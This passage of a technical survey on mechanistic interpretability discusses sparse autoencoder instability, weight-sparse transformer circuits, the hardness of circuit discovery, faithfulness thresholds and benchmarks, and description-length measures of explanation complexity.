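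The instability arises because these SAEs score every feature and keep only the highest-scoring ones, up to the limit. Rare features often score just above the cut-off, so a small change in wording can push them below it. Some of the problem is fixable, since a change to the training objective raised the rate for rare features by 8.8 percentage points with little effect on reconstruction.

Two dictionaries can also reconstruct a network about equally well while containing mostly different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with references trained on 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on 50 million tokens generally came very close to the references in reconstruction. But for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 29% of the features learned from 50 million tokens had a close match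 in the reference dictionary, and only 2% of those learned from 5 million tokens did.

Ghosh and colleagues also describe work by Paulo and Belrose, who trained SAEs on the same data with different random seeds and got substantially different features. Later studies found that the features still span similar spaces, and that the unstable ones contribute little to reconstruction. The circle shows how different seeds can lead to different features. Rotating all $N$ features by the same angle gives a different dictionary with the same largest error, and nothing in the data favours one over the other.

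Other researchers have questioned whether SAE features are the right units. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs do not find canonical units of analysis, and Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs against random baselines in 2026. Huang and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that low reconstruction error can make features look better than they are.

Networks may still have a compact description, and the dictionary may be the wrong way to look for it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a language model's MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of an SAE. If that holds widely, an account of a network could use the network's own neurons, and the account's size would not have to include a separate dictionary.

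### Networks trained to have few connections

Researchers can also train networks that are easier to describe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing how many they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

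They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same loss on the training data.

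The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces one signal that indicates an opening quotation mark and another that records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Understanding a circuit like this took a researcher about a day.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a high enough average indicates a nested list. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. It did, both in the full sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for their account than a low loss on the original task, because they used the account to predict a failure on inputs they had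 not used to build it.

These circuits are small partly because each covers only one narrow task. The six channels that carry the bracket count have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the components that Gao and colleagues left out of their simplified account have another 1,217. Many of these connections presumably serve other tasks, so a short description of one behaviour does not imply a short description of the model.

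The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed total number of parameters, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model larger improves this tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports the same limit and the same heavy use of computation. Gao and colleagues do not expect their method to explain the most advanced models in full, and acknowledge that such models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

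The tasks were easy enough that small circuits are not very surprising. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked more broadly whether single weights have a simple role across all of a model's training data. They set one weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A weight passed if its rule reliably accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect on new text and applied to no more than half of all positions.

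| Model | Non-zero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still failed. Even if every weight had passed, a list with one rule per weight would be longer than the network, because a weight takes up two to four bytes and a one-line rule takes dozens.

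Some of the small circuits may also misrepresent the models. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, although the advantage was weaker on one of three tasks. Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The circuit search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for choosing the correct pronoun. Because the model never learned the nonsense task, the search may be creating the mechanisms it appears to find.

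This result does not apply directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori deleted nodes by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average values. With average values, even Drori's pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Preventing the model from rescaling its activations after the deletions also made the circuits much larger. The size of the smallest circuit therefore depends heavily on how the researcher removes the other nodes. Drori blames the search method for the misleading circuits and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

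It is also unclear how much a sparse model reveals about the dense models people use. Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed a quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. The result is promising, but they tried the method on only two tasks.

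*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes a trained dense model's attention sparse through further training. On two tasks, the most important attention heads before and after this training overlapped by only about 40% to 50%. The paper treats the difference as expected because the method is meant to reorganise the model's computation. But this means the simpler circuit may describe a different computation from the original model's.

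### Finding a small circuit is hard

A loop may collapse even if a small abstraction exists, because the loop may not find that abstraction. Suppose three neurons contribute 1, 5 and −5 to a total, and the network answers yes if the total is between 0.5 and 1.5. The contributions add up to 1, so the answer is yes. Deleting any one neuron changes the total to 0, −4 or 6, and the answer becomes no. A method that deletes one neuron at a time would therefore stop immediately and classify all three as necessary. But the first neuron is enough by itself, because the other two cancel out.

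To avoid this trap, a method has to consider deleting several neurons together, and a network with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ possible subsets. Choosing contributions that add up to a particular total is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study the general problem for multi-layer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network. One version asks for a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output on a single input when every other neuron is removed. This problem is NP-hard, and it remains hard when the number of layers is limited. Some versions are harder still, including ones that require the circuit to match the network on every input. They also prove that, for many versions, no fast method can guarantee a result close to the best one.

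These are worst-case results, so they do not show that finding small circuits in trained networks is always hard. Gao and colleagues found small circuits by using gradient descent to choose which nodes to keep, considering many nodes at once. Their method left some unnecessary nodes, which they removed by hand, and it cannot show that no smaller circuit exists. When a loop ends with a large circuit, the analyst usually can't tell whether the network is complicated or the search was poor.

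Adolfi and colleagues also identify a more modest goal that a fast algorithm can reach, which is to find a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour and contains at least one neuron that the analyst knows to be essential to it, but it may also contain unnecessary ones. An analyst can find one by putting the neurons in order and deleting them from the front. The full network works and an empty one does not, so at some point a single deletion must break the circuit. The analyst can find that point among 1,000 neurons in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range where it could lie.

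The circuit just before the break is quasi-minimal, but it can be almost any size. In the three-neuron example, if the neuron that contributes 1 comes first in the order, the method can correctly identify that neuron as essential and still return all three neurons.

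## Thresholds for approximate faithfulness

Every search for a small circuit needs a rule for when a candidate is faithful enough. Requiring perfect agreement often makes the search end at the full network, so researchers accept an abstraction whose errors stay within a tolerance. Its size then depends on the tolerance, how they measure error and which inputs they test.

### Worst-case and average distance

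Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, define approximate abstraction with an example from climate science. The detailed model contains wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points in the Pacific, while the high-level model has one variable for the wind and one for the temperature pattern. We can predict the effect of changing the winds either by running the detailed model and then summarising the temperatures it produces, or by summarising the winds first and then running the high-level model. The abstraction is exact if both routes always give the same result, and approximate with tolerance $\alpha$ if their results are never more than $\alpha$ apart.

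For a network and interchange interventions, the condition becomes

$$\max_{X,\,b,\,s}\; d\big(L_{X\leftarrow s}(b),\, H_{X\leftarrow s}(b)\big) \le \alpha,$$

where $L$ and $H$ are the answers of the network and the high-level model after the swap, and $d$ is the distance between them. The researcher has to choose $d$, the inputs and variables to test, and $\alpha$.

This is a worst-case condition, so one bad swap is enough to fail it. When some inputs are more likely than others, Beckers and colleagues also allow error to be measured by the average distance over inputs, or by the probability of an error of at least a given size. The three measures can rank accounts differently. Suppose account A is wrong by 0.1 on every input, while account B is exact on 99% of inputs and wrong by 5 on the rest.

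| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Largest error | 0.1 | 5 |
| Share of inputs with an error of at least 1 | 0% | 1% |

B is better on average but much worse in the worst case. It suits someone who wants a rough picture of typical behaviour, while A is better for someone who needs a limit on how wrong the account can be.

IIA is based on an average distance, where the distance is 0 when the two answers match and 1 when they differ, so an IIA of 0.98 means an average distance of 0.02. A worst-case threshold doesn't help with this distance, because any tolerance below 1 rules out every mismatch, which makes the condition exact again. IIA also averages over the variables, whereas the averages in Beckers and colleagues still take the worst intervention. A high IIA can therefore hide a faulty variable. If nine variables pass every swap and a tenth passes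 only 80%, a test that covers all ten equally gives an overall IIA of 0.98.

### How a cut-off sets the size of a circuit

Automated circuit discovery usually gives each connection, or edge, a score for how much it affects the network's answer, and keeps the edges that score above a cut-off. Nearly every edge in a trained network has some effect, so a cut-off near zero keeps almost the whole network. A high cut-off gives a small circuit but doesn't limit its total error, since a thousand discarded edges with tiny effects may together have a substantial effect.

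Other methods apply the threshold to the circuit as a whole. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, start with the full network and consider its parts one at a time, removing each part if the remaining circuit stays within a tolerance $\delta$. One of their networks recognises handwritten digits and has 34 neurons in three layers. For each circuit, they took three images of the same digit and required the circuit's score for that digit to stay within $\delta$ of the network's. They set removed neurons to zero.

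One version of the search checked the circuit on only the three images. The other required proof that the circuit stayed within the tolerance even if every pixel changed by up to 0.01.

| Tolerance $\delta$ | Average neurons kept, three images checked | Average neurons kept, proof required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.7 | 22.0 |
| 2.0 | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| 3.0 | 9.4 | 12.3 |

Loosening the tolerance from 0.5 to 3 shrinks the circuit from 58% of the network to 28%, and these figures don't show which tolerance is right. The range of inputs matters as much. With $\delta$ fixed at 2, circuits that had to stay faithful under pixel changes of 0.005 kept 14.5 neurons on average, and those that had to stay faithful under changes of 0.05 kept 28.8, or 85% of the network. Even a tolerance that looks generous can therefore make the circuit collapse to the full network if it must hold over a wide enough range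 of inputs.

### Scoring circuits at many sizes

Researchers can avoid depending on a single cut-off by measuring faithfulness at many circuit sizes. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), does this for four language models and four types of task, including indirect object identification (the names task), which Sutter and colleagues also used.

Each input comes with a fixed counterfactual input, usually one with a different right answer. To test a circuit, the benchmark gives every edge outside it the value that the edge would have on the counterfactual input. It then measures $m$, how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the counterfactual one. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

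$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with every edge replaced. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the network's preference, and 1 means that it matches the network's preference exactly.

The benchmark measures $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges,

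$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the network's, and zero is best. The two can diverge sharply because a circuit may leave out parts of the network that work against the right answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a later competition on the benchmark, in which one method had a CPR of 3.20 for Gemma-2-2B on the names task. Averaged over all sizes, its circuits preferred the right name about three times as strongly as the network did. Since a high CPR doesn't show that a circuit behaves like the network, CMD is the better measure for an abstraction.

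For GPT-2-small on the names task, the benchmark's strongest methods had a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03, while random circuits had 0.75, the score for circuits that recover nothing until they include every edge. Methods that selected whole components instead of edges did poorly, one with a CMD of 0.38, because selecting a component includes all its outgoing edges.

A method can have a low CMD even if its tiny circuits are unfaithful. CMD integrates over circuit size, so sizes between 50% and 100% of the edges make up half of the range, and sizes below 1% make up only a hundredth. A method whose circuits recover nothing with 2% of the edges or fewer, but match the network perfectly from 5% upwards, would still have a CMD of about 0.03. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of size is mainly useful for comparing methods. A researcher who wants to know whether a circuit with 1% of the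 edges is acceptable has to look at the faithfulness curve and still needs a threshold.

Good average results may also not carry over to another model or task. One competition entry discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. Its CMD was 0.08 or lower in most tests, but 0.45 for Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions, where simpler methods scored between 0.09 and 0.16.

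### Covering fewer inputs

A researcher can also meet a threshold by applying the account to fewer inputs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes an early version of this approach for networks that judge how one sentence relates to another. It builds a graph of 1,000 examples, of the kind Li and colleagues later used, and looks for the largest set in which every pair is connected. Li and colleagues accepted 98% faithfulness, but this method requires 100% and measures how many inputs the account can cover.

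*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* lets the researcher adjust the tradeoff by choosing a level of faithfulness first, then looking for the combination of models that covers the most inputs. The model with no internal structure covers the remaining inputs.

Because the unstructured model always passes, a faithfulness score for the combination means little unless the researcher also reports coverage. Suppose a structured account is right only 60% of the time, and its failures are spread evenly over the inputs. If the researcher applies it to 12.5% of inputs and leaves the rest to the unstructured model, the combination is wrong on $0.125 \times 0.4 = 5\%$ of inputs. It then meets a 95% threshold, even though the structured account covers few inputs and is often wrong on those.

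The method is more useful when the failures are concentrated. If the same account is always right on 60% of inputs and always wrong on the rest, and a simple rule separates the two groups, the researcher can cover that 60% with no errors. The positional account of Gemma came close to this. The rule that assigns inputs to models becomes part of the account, and a complicated rule could hide complexity just as an alignment map can.

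### Circuits with provable guarantees

A circuit that matches the network on a few sampled inputs may differ from it on inputs very close to them. To test for this, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then use a neural network verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than $\delta$ within a region around the sampled images.

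Hadad and colleagues can also prove a second guarantee, about the values that replace the removed parts. Researchers usually set these values to zero or to an average. The second guarantee instead requires the circuit to stay within the tolerance for every set of values that those parts could take on inputs from a given region. Verifying both guarantees together is possible but takes more work.

The tests used four small vision networks. In all but the digit network, the removable parts were convolutional filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image. The table compares circuits from a search that checked only sampled images with circuits from one that proved the first guarantee.

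| Network's task | Parts in the network | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding aircraft on the ground | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 |

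The proved circuits are only slightly larger than those found with samples, so the main drawback is the extra computation. Searching with samples took less than a second, while searching with proofs took about ten minutes on the digit network and 50 minutes on the object network. Verifiers can't yet handle the most advanced models. Each guarantee also covers only small neighbourhoods around three images, so a circuit proved for three images of a seven doesn't explain how the network recognises sevens in general.

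Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four ways in which a circuit can be minimal. A small example adapted from theirs has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six parts. One part computes $x_2$, two compute $x_1$, two compute $x_1 \oplus x_2$ (true if exactly one input is true), and one always outputs 0. The network combines all six with $\oplus$. The duplicates cancel, so its output is $x_2$.

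| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example of a faithful circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks the circuit | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | $x_2,\ x_1,\ x_1$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | $x_1,\ x_1 \oplus x_2$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | $x_2$ |

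Removing parts one at a time normally guarantees only the weaker kinds of minimality. It guarantees a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful. This condition fails in the earlier example of neurons contributing 1, 5 and −5, where the first neuron is faithful alone but not with the second. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds when the verifier checks both guarantees, provided the replacement values cover at least the tested inputs and can be mixed freely.

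Under the same conditions, researchers can put a lower limit on the size of the smallest faithful circuit by finding small groups of parts whose removal breaks the network. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each such group, so the smallest set that does this can't be larger than the smallest faithful circuit. In some runs on the digit network, the one-at-a-time search found a circuit of exactly this minimum size. This proved that no smaller circuit would pass, which the search alone could not have shown.

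### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

Language models are too large for this kind of proof, but a statistical guarantee is possible. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction and let the rest of the model run as usual. They call this altered model a proxy, and it may use only features that appeared in an earlier sample of text. They then prove that

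$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon + \Delta\eta.$$

$R(M)$ and $R(h)$ are the average prediction losses of the original model and the proxy. The second term, $\epsilon$, is the average change in loss from using the SAE's reconstruction. The last term is the probability $\eta$ that an input needs a feature outside the earlier sample, multiplied by $\Delta$, the largest possible difference in loss. The paper estimates each term on new text and adds a margin for sampling error.

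A layer passes if the resulting bound is below the loss of a model that guesses uniformly among all tokens. SAEs for GPT-2-small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B all passed at the layers chosen for the main test. In Llama, the result depended heavily on the layer.

| Layer of Llama-3-8B | Proxy and model predict the same top token | Lowest bound possible with unlimited data | Can pass (limit 16.97 bits)? |
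|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 26.29 bits | No |
| 16 | 18.1% | 17.05 bits | No |
| 20 | 36.2% | 12.52 bits | Yes |
| 30 | 67.0% | 7.17 bits | Yes |

The pass mark is so low that layer 20 passes even though the proxy's top prediction differs from the model's nearly two-thirds of the time. The certificate can rule out an SAE that loses almost everything, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness, and the rate of agreement is more informative. The early layers may also look worse than they should, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal imposed the same kind of limit on active features at every layer, whether or not the SAE was trained with it.

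### Rare inputs

An account that agrees with a network 99% of the time is still wrong on 10,000 of every million queries. Those failures could include the cases that matter most, such as the one prompt in a thousand that makes a model behave dangerously. The usual tests can miss such cases by design. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, for example, tests high-level variables only on inputs that the network answers correctly, so a high score on those tests gives no evidence of how the network makes mistakes.

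Beckers and colleagues reply that abstractions are often meant to ignore rare cases. Someone who sets a room to 70°F does not consider that one corner might be scorching and the rest frozen, even though the average could still be 70°F. Beckers and colleagues therefore let the analyst weight the detailed ways of carrying out an intervention by how likely they are.

This reply works when rare cases are also unimportant, as they are for a question about how a model usually retrieves a name. It doesn't help determine whether a model would ever do something harmful, because an attacker can search for the exceptions. In each of the four vision networks, fewer than half of the sampled circuits held across even a small region. A safety claim needs a worst-case threshold over a stated set of inputs, or at least a separate threshold for dangerous inputs.

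### Errors that add up

Researchers often explain a network one part at a time. If an explanation has ten parts, each right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, all ten are right together $0.99^{10} \approx 90.4\%$ of the time. With 100 parts, the figure is about 37%. If the errors are not independent, the figure for ten parts can fall only slightly, to 90%. This happens when the errors never coincide, so that each part fails on a different 1% of inputs.

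More seriously, this arithmetic assumes each part stays 99% reliable when the others are only approximate. A part tested inside the original network may behave differently when it receives slightly wrong inputs. Beckers and colleagues prove that approximating a detailed model to within $\alpha$ and then abstracting it exactly can produce a final error as large as $k\alpha$, where $k$ is the largest factor by which the translation to the high-level model can stretch a difference. If the exact abstraction comes first and is then approximated to within $\alpha$, the error stays within $\alpha$.

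In Llama, an error introduced at an early layer can grow much larger in later layers. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the original model with the SAE proxy immediately after the replacement and again after further layers. For replacements at layers 4 and 8, the difference grew sharply within one or two layers and ended above 11 bits. For replacements at layers 24, 28 and 30, it started small and grew little.

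One method in the benchmark computes the exact effect of replacing each edge individually, but this does not solve the problem. Its CMD on the names task was 0.02 for GPT-2-small but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5-0.5B. Mueller and colleagues suggest that individual effects may not predict the effect of replacing many edges together, although they also ran this slow method on fewer examples.

The best response is to set the threshold for the assembled account. The benchmark does this for circuits by replacing all the excluded edges at once, so its score reflects how errors build up or cancel out. The same approach works for a high-level model with a few variables, but ten variables can be swapped in 1,023 combinations, each with many possible inputs. Researchers can test only a sample of these, so they may still miss some combined errors in large accounts.

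### The choice of measure

A faithfulness threshold of 95% means little if a reasonable change of method can lower the score to 60%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) finds that small changes in how researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness often lead to significantly different scores. One such choice is whether to replace the parts outside the circuit with zeros, averages or values from another input, and it greatly changed the size of Drori's pronoun circuit.

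The method of finding a circuit also has to suit the method of scoring it. For GPT-2-small on the names task, one search had a CMD of 0.03 when it used values from counterfactual inputs and 0.29 when it used averages. The benchmark scored both with counterfactual values, which favours the search that used them. Circuit size also depends on how the output is measured. In the digit network, circuits checked on three images kept an average of 5.2 neurons if they only had to preserve half of the right digit's lead over the runner-up. They kept 12.6 if the right digit's score had to stay within 2 of the network's, and 25.6 if the scores for all ten digits had to stay within 4.

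These differences are partly legitimate because the measures test different things. In the names task, replacing a name with a random one tests how the network ranks a name from the sentence above one from outside it. Exchanging the two names tests how it ranks one above the other, so there is no reason to expect the two circuits to match. Beckers and colleagues leave the distance unspecified for a similar reason: one researcher may care about errors in a person's height and another about errors in gender.

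This reply works only if the researcher chooses the measure before seeing the scores. It also doesn't help when the question doesn't favour one measure, as in the choice between zeros and averages as replacement values. The guarantee over a range of replacement values can help there. On the digit network, circuits with this guarantee kept 17.0 neurons on average, compared with 20.0 for circuits found using zeros and 19.2 for those found using averages. Only 58% of the circuits found using zeros and 56% of those found using averages stayed faithful across the range. The guaranteed circuits are probably smaller because their replacement values come from real activations, which disturb the network less than zeros do. But the researcher still has to choose the range, and a narrow one makes the guarantee easy to obtain.

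## Complexity budgets

A faithfulness threshold limits how wrong an abstraction can be but not its size, so a loop can satisfy the threshold by expanding the abstraction into the full network. A complexity budget limits the size. The simplest budget is a fixed cap, such as 50 bits, but someone still has to pick the number. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, from statistics, avoids that choice by measuring size and error in the same unit and minimising the total.

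### A rule and its exceptions

Suppose an analyst wants to send a colleague a network's answers to every input, using as few bits as possible. The analyst can send an explanation that predicts the answers, followed by corrections for the inputs on which it fails. This is a two-part code:

$$\text{total bits} = \text{bits of the explanation} + \text{bits needed to correct its errors}.$$

The bits of the explanation include those of any alignment map.

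An analyst is describing to a colleague a network that answers yes or no to each of 256 inputs. The analyst first sends a rule, then the number of exceptions to it. That number takes 9 bits because it has 257 possible values, from 0 to 256, and 8 bits cover only 256. Each exception takes another 8 bits to identify, and the colleague corrects it by reversing the rule's answer.

| Explanation | Bits for the rule | Exceptions | Bits for corrections | Total |
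|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude rule | 10 | 20 | 169 | 179 |
| Better rule | 40 | 5 | 49 | 89 |
| Exact rule | 90 | 0 | 9 | 99 |
| Table of answers | 256 | none | none | 256 |

Refining the crude rule adds 30 bits to it but removes 15 exceptions of 8 bits each, saving 120 bits. The next refinement would make the rule exact, but it would add 50 bits and save only 40, so the loop should stop before it, at a total of 89 bits. A refinement is worth making here if it adds fewer than 8 bits for every exception it removes. The five remaining exceptions stay in the account as a list, so the colleague can still reconstruct all 256 answers.

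The table caps the description at 256 bits. If every rule leads to a longer total, the analyst sends the table instead and learns that this code offers nothing shorter. This happens for most functions. There are $2^{256}$ yes/no functions on 256 inputs but fewer than $2^{90}$ messages of 89 bits or less, so fewer than one function in $2^{166}$ has a description that short. An 89-bit description is therefore strong evidence of a real pattern, provided the analyst chose the code before looking at the answers.

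This count treats all exceptions alike, so the total is the same whether all five are trivial or one is the input that makes a model behave dangerously. The count also covers only the network's answers. The two formulas in the Boolean task of Li and colleagues always give the same answers, so the total would favour the shorter formula whichever one the network computed. To test the mechanism, the analyst would have to include the results of interchange interventions in the data to send.

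### Fixing the error and minimising the size

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) start from the two-part code. They fix a tolerance for error and look for the least complex explanation that meets it, rather than minimising the sum of the code's two parts.

Their reason is that a researcher knows the network exactly. In statistics, minimising the sum protects against fitting noise. A record of temperatures contains measurement errors, and a curve that passes through every point fits those errors along with the actual temperatures. A network's weights determine its answer to every input, so there is no noise to fit. Every disagreement between the explanation and the network is a fault in the explanation, and the researcher can decide how many faults to accept.

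In the toy case, the sum always selects the 40-bit rule. With a fixed tolerance, the choice depends on the researcher's purpose. A tolerance of 10% selects the 10-bit rule, which fails on 7.8% of inputs. A tolerance of 2% selects the 40-bit rule, and a tolerance of zero selects the 90-bit rule.

The argument is sound for a network with 256 inputs. For a language model, the researcher knows the weights but can check only a sample of inputs, and a long explanation may fit accidents of the sample. The sum still gives some protection against that. With a fixed tolerance, the researcher needs a separate test on new inputs and must also choose the tolerance.

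Gauderis and colleagues apply the tolerance to every component that the explanation covers. A reader must be able to reconstruct what each component does, to within the tolerance. This excludes useless descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which are true of every component. They argue that someone who can reconstruct all the components can also reconstruct the whole. This is true when the tolerance is zero, but with a larger tolerance, small errors in the components can grow from layer to layer.

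They measure complexity by the compositional description length, which has three parts:

$$L = L(\text{wiring}) + \sum_{f} L(f) + L(\text{interpretation}).$$

The first part describes how the components connect, the second describes each component $f$, and the third links the components to concepts that people understand. The result is an upper limit on the length of the shortest version of the explanation.

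For example, a function of eight binary inputs needs a 256-bit table if we treat it as one component. Suppose it computes one result from the first four inputs and another from the last four, then compares the two. Two 16-bit tables and a 4-bit table for the comparison describe these three components in 36 bits. Recording which component each input feeds takes 8 more bits, for a total of 44.

Gauderis and colleagues call such a change a compressive refinement. It divides the function into simpler parts without changing the function itself, whereas refinement in a CEGAR loop restores lost distinctions. It helps as long as the division removes more complexity from the parts than the extra wiring adds.

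The interpretation term, the third part of the sum, can cancel this gain. If the three small tables don't correspond to anything people have a name for, explaining them may take more than the 212 bits saved. Under the paper's parsimony criterion, a compressive refinement gives a shorter overall explanation if and only if it saves at least as much on wiring and components as it adds to the interpretation term. This follows from defining the total as a sum, so the hard part is measuring the interpretation term, which depends on the reader.

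The proposed solution is a code that gives shorter descriptions to components that people find easier to interpret, perhaps because they are sparse or low-dimensional. Under such a code, compressing an explanation always makes it easier to interpret. But designing the code requires already knowing what people find easy. The framework is a theoretical foundation, and efficient measurement of complexity and faithfulness remains future work.

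### How many bits a sparse autoencoder saves

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply description length to SAEs. They treat an SAE as a way to send a network's activations to someone else. For each token, the sender transmits which features are active and how strongly. If $L_0$ features are active out of a dictionary of $D$, and each strength takes $B$ bits, this needs at most about

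$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D) \text{ bits}.$$

The paper compares an SAE for GPT-2 with two extreme alternatives. The SAE has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active at a time, and each active feature's strength takes 7 bits, so the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. The second alternative is a dictionary with a separate feature for the activations produced by every possible sequence of 128 tokens, with only one feature active at a time. Identifying one of $50{,}257^{128}$ features takes 1,999 bits, and the formula adds 7 for the strength, giving about 2,006. The paper gives 13,993 bits, which seems to be a slip, since that is 1,999 multiplied by 7.

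The SAE still needs the fewest bits, but its advantage over the one-feature code is much smaller than the paper suggests. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance in the activations and the alternatives lose nothing. The leftover errors are about a quarter as large as the original activations ($\sqrt{0.07} \approx 0.26$), so each takes about 2 fewer bits to send at the same precision. By this rough calculation, correcting all 768 would take about 3,800 bits and bring the SAE's total to about 5,200, close to the number needed to send the activations directly. Most of the SAE's reduction in bits compared with direct transmission therefore comes from leaving out detail, which is acceptable only if that detail doesn't matter.

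The comparison also leaves out the dictionary itself, because the sender transmits it only once while the number of tokens keeps growing. This is reasonable for a dictionary of 25,000 features, which takes about 19 million numbers, but not for one with $50{,}257^{128}$ entries. The size of its dictionary is the real reason to reject the one-feature code.

On images of handwritten digits, description length identified a useful middle ground. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes and compared those with the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries with many active features learned dots and fragments, and encoding the strengths of all those active features took many bits. Very large dictionaries with few active features learned near-copies of whole digits from the training set, and specifying which features were active took many bits. SAEs between these extremes gave the shortest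 descriptions, and their features looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

Description length can also help determine when to split a feature. Suppose two concepts each occur in 10% of texts. A dictionary can have one feature for each concept, or three features: one for the first concept alone, one for the second alone and one for both together. The three-feature dictionary always has fewer active features on average, so a researcher who rewards only sparsity would always split. Under the paper's formula for description length, whether splitting saves bits depends on how often the concepts occur together.

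| Texts containing both concepts | Average active features, two-feature and three-feature dictionary | Average bits per text, two-feature and three-feature dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (unrelated concepts) | 0.20 and 0.19 | 0.94 and 0.95 |
| 8% (closely linked concepts) | 0.20 and 0.12 | 0.94 and 0.69 |

Adding a feature for a combination of concepts adds slightly more complexity than it saves when the concepts are unrelated, but when they are closely linked, the combination is common enough to justify its own feature.

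A larger change is to treat features as blocks of directions instead of single directions. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) group directions this way so that one block can represent a concept that varies in several ways. They count the bits needed to identify the active blocks, specify the values within them, and encode the leftover error, plus a share of the bits for the dictionary. This count fixes both omissions in the GPT-2 comparison.

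Grouping features into blocks saves bits mainly because one label covers several directions. Choosing 30 active features out of 3,000 takes about 239 bits. If the same features form 1,000 blocks of three, choosing 10 active blocks takes about 78 bits.

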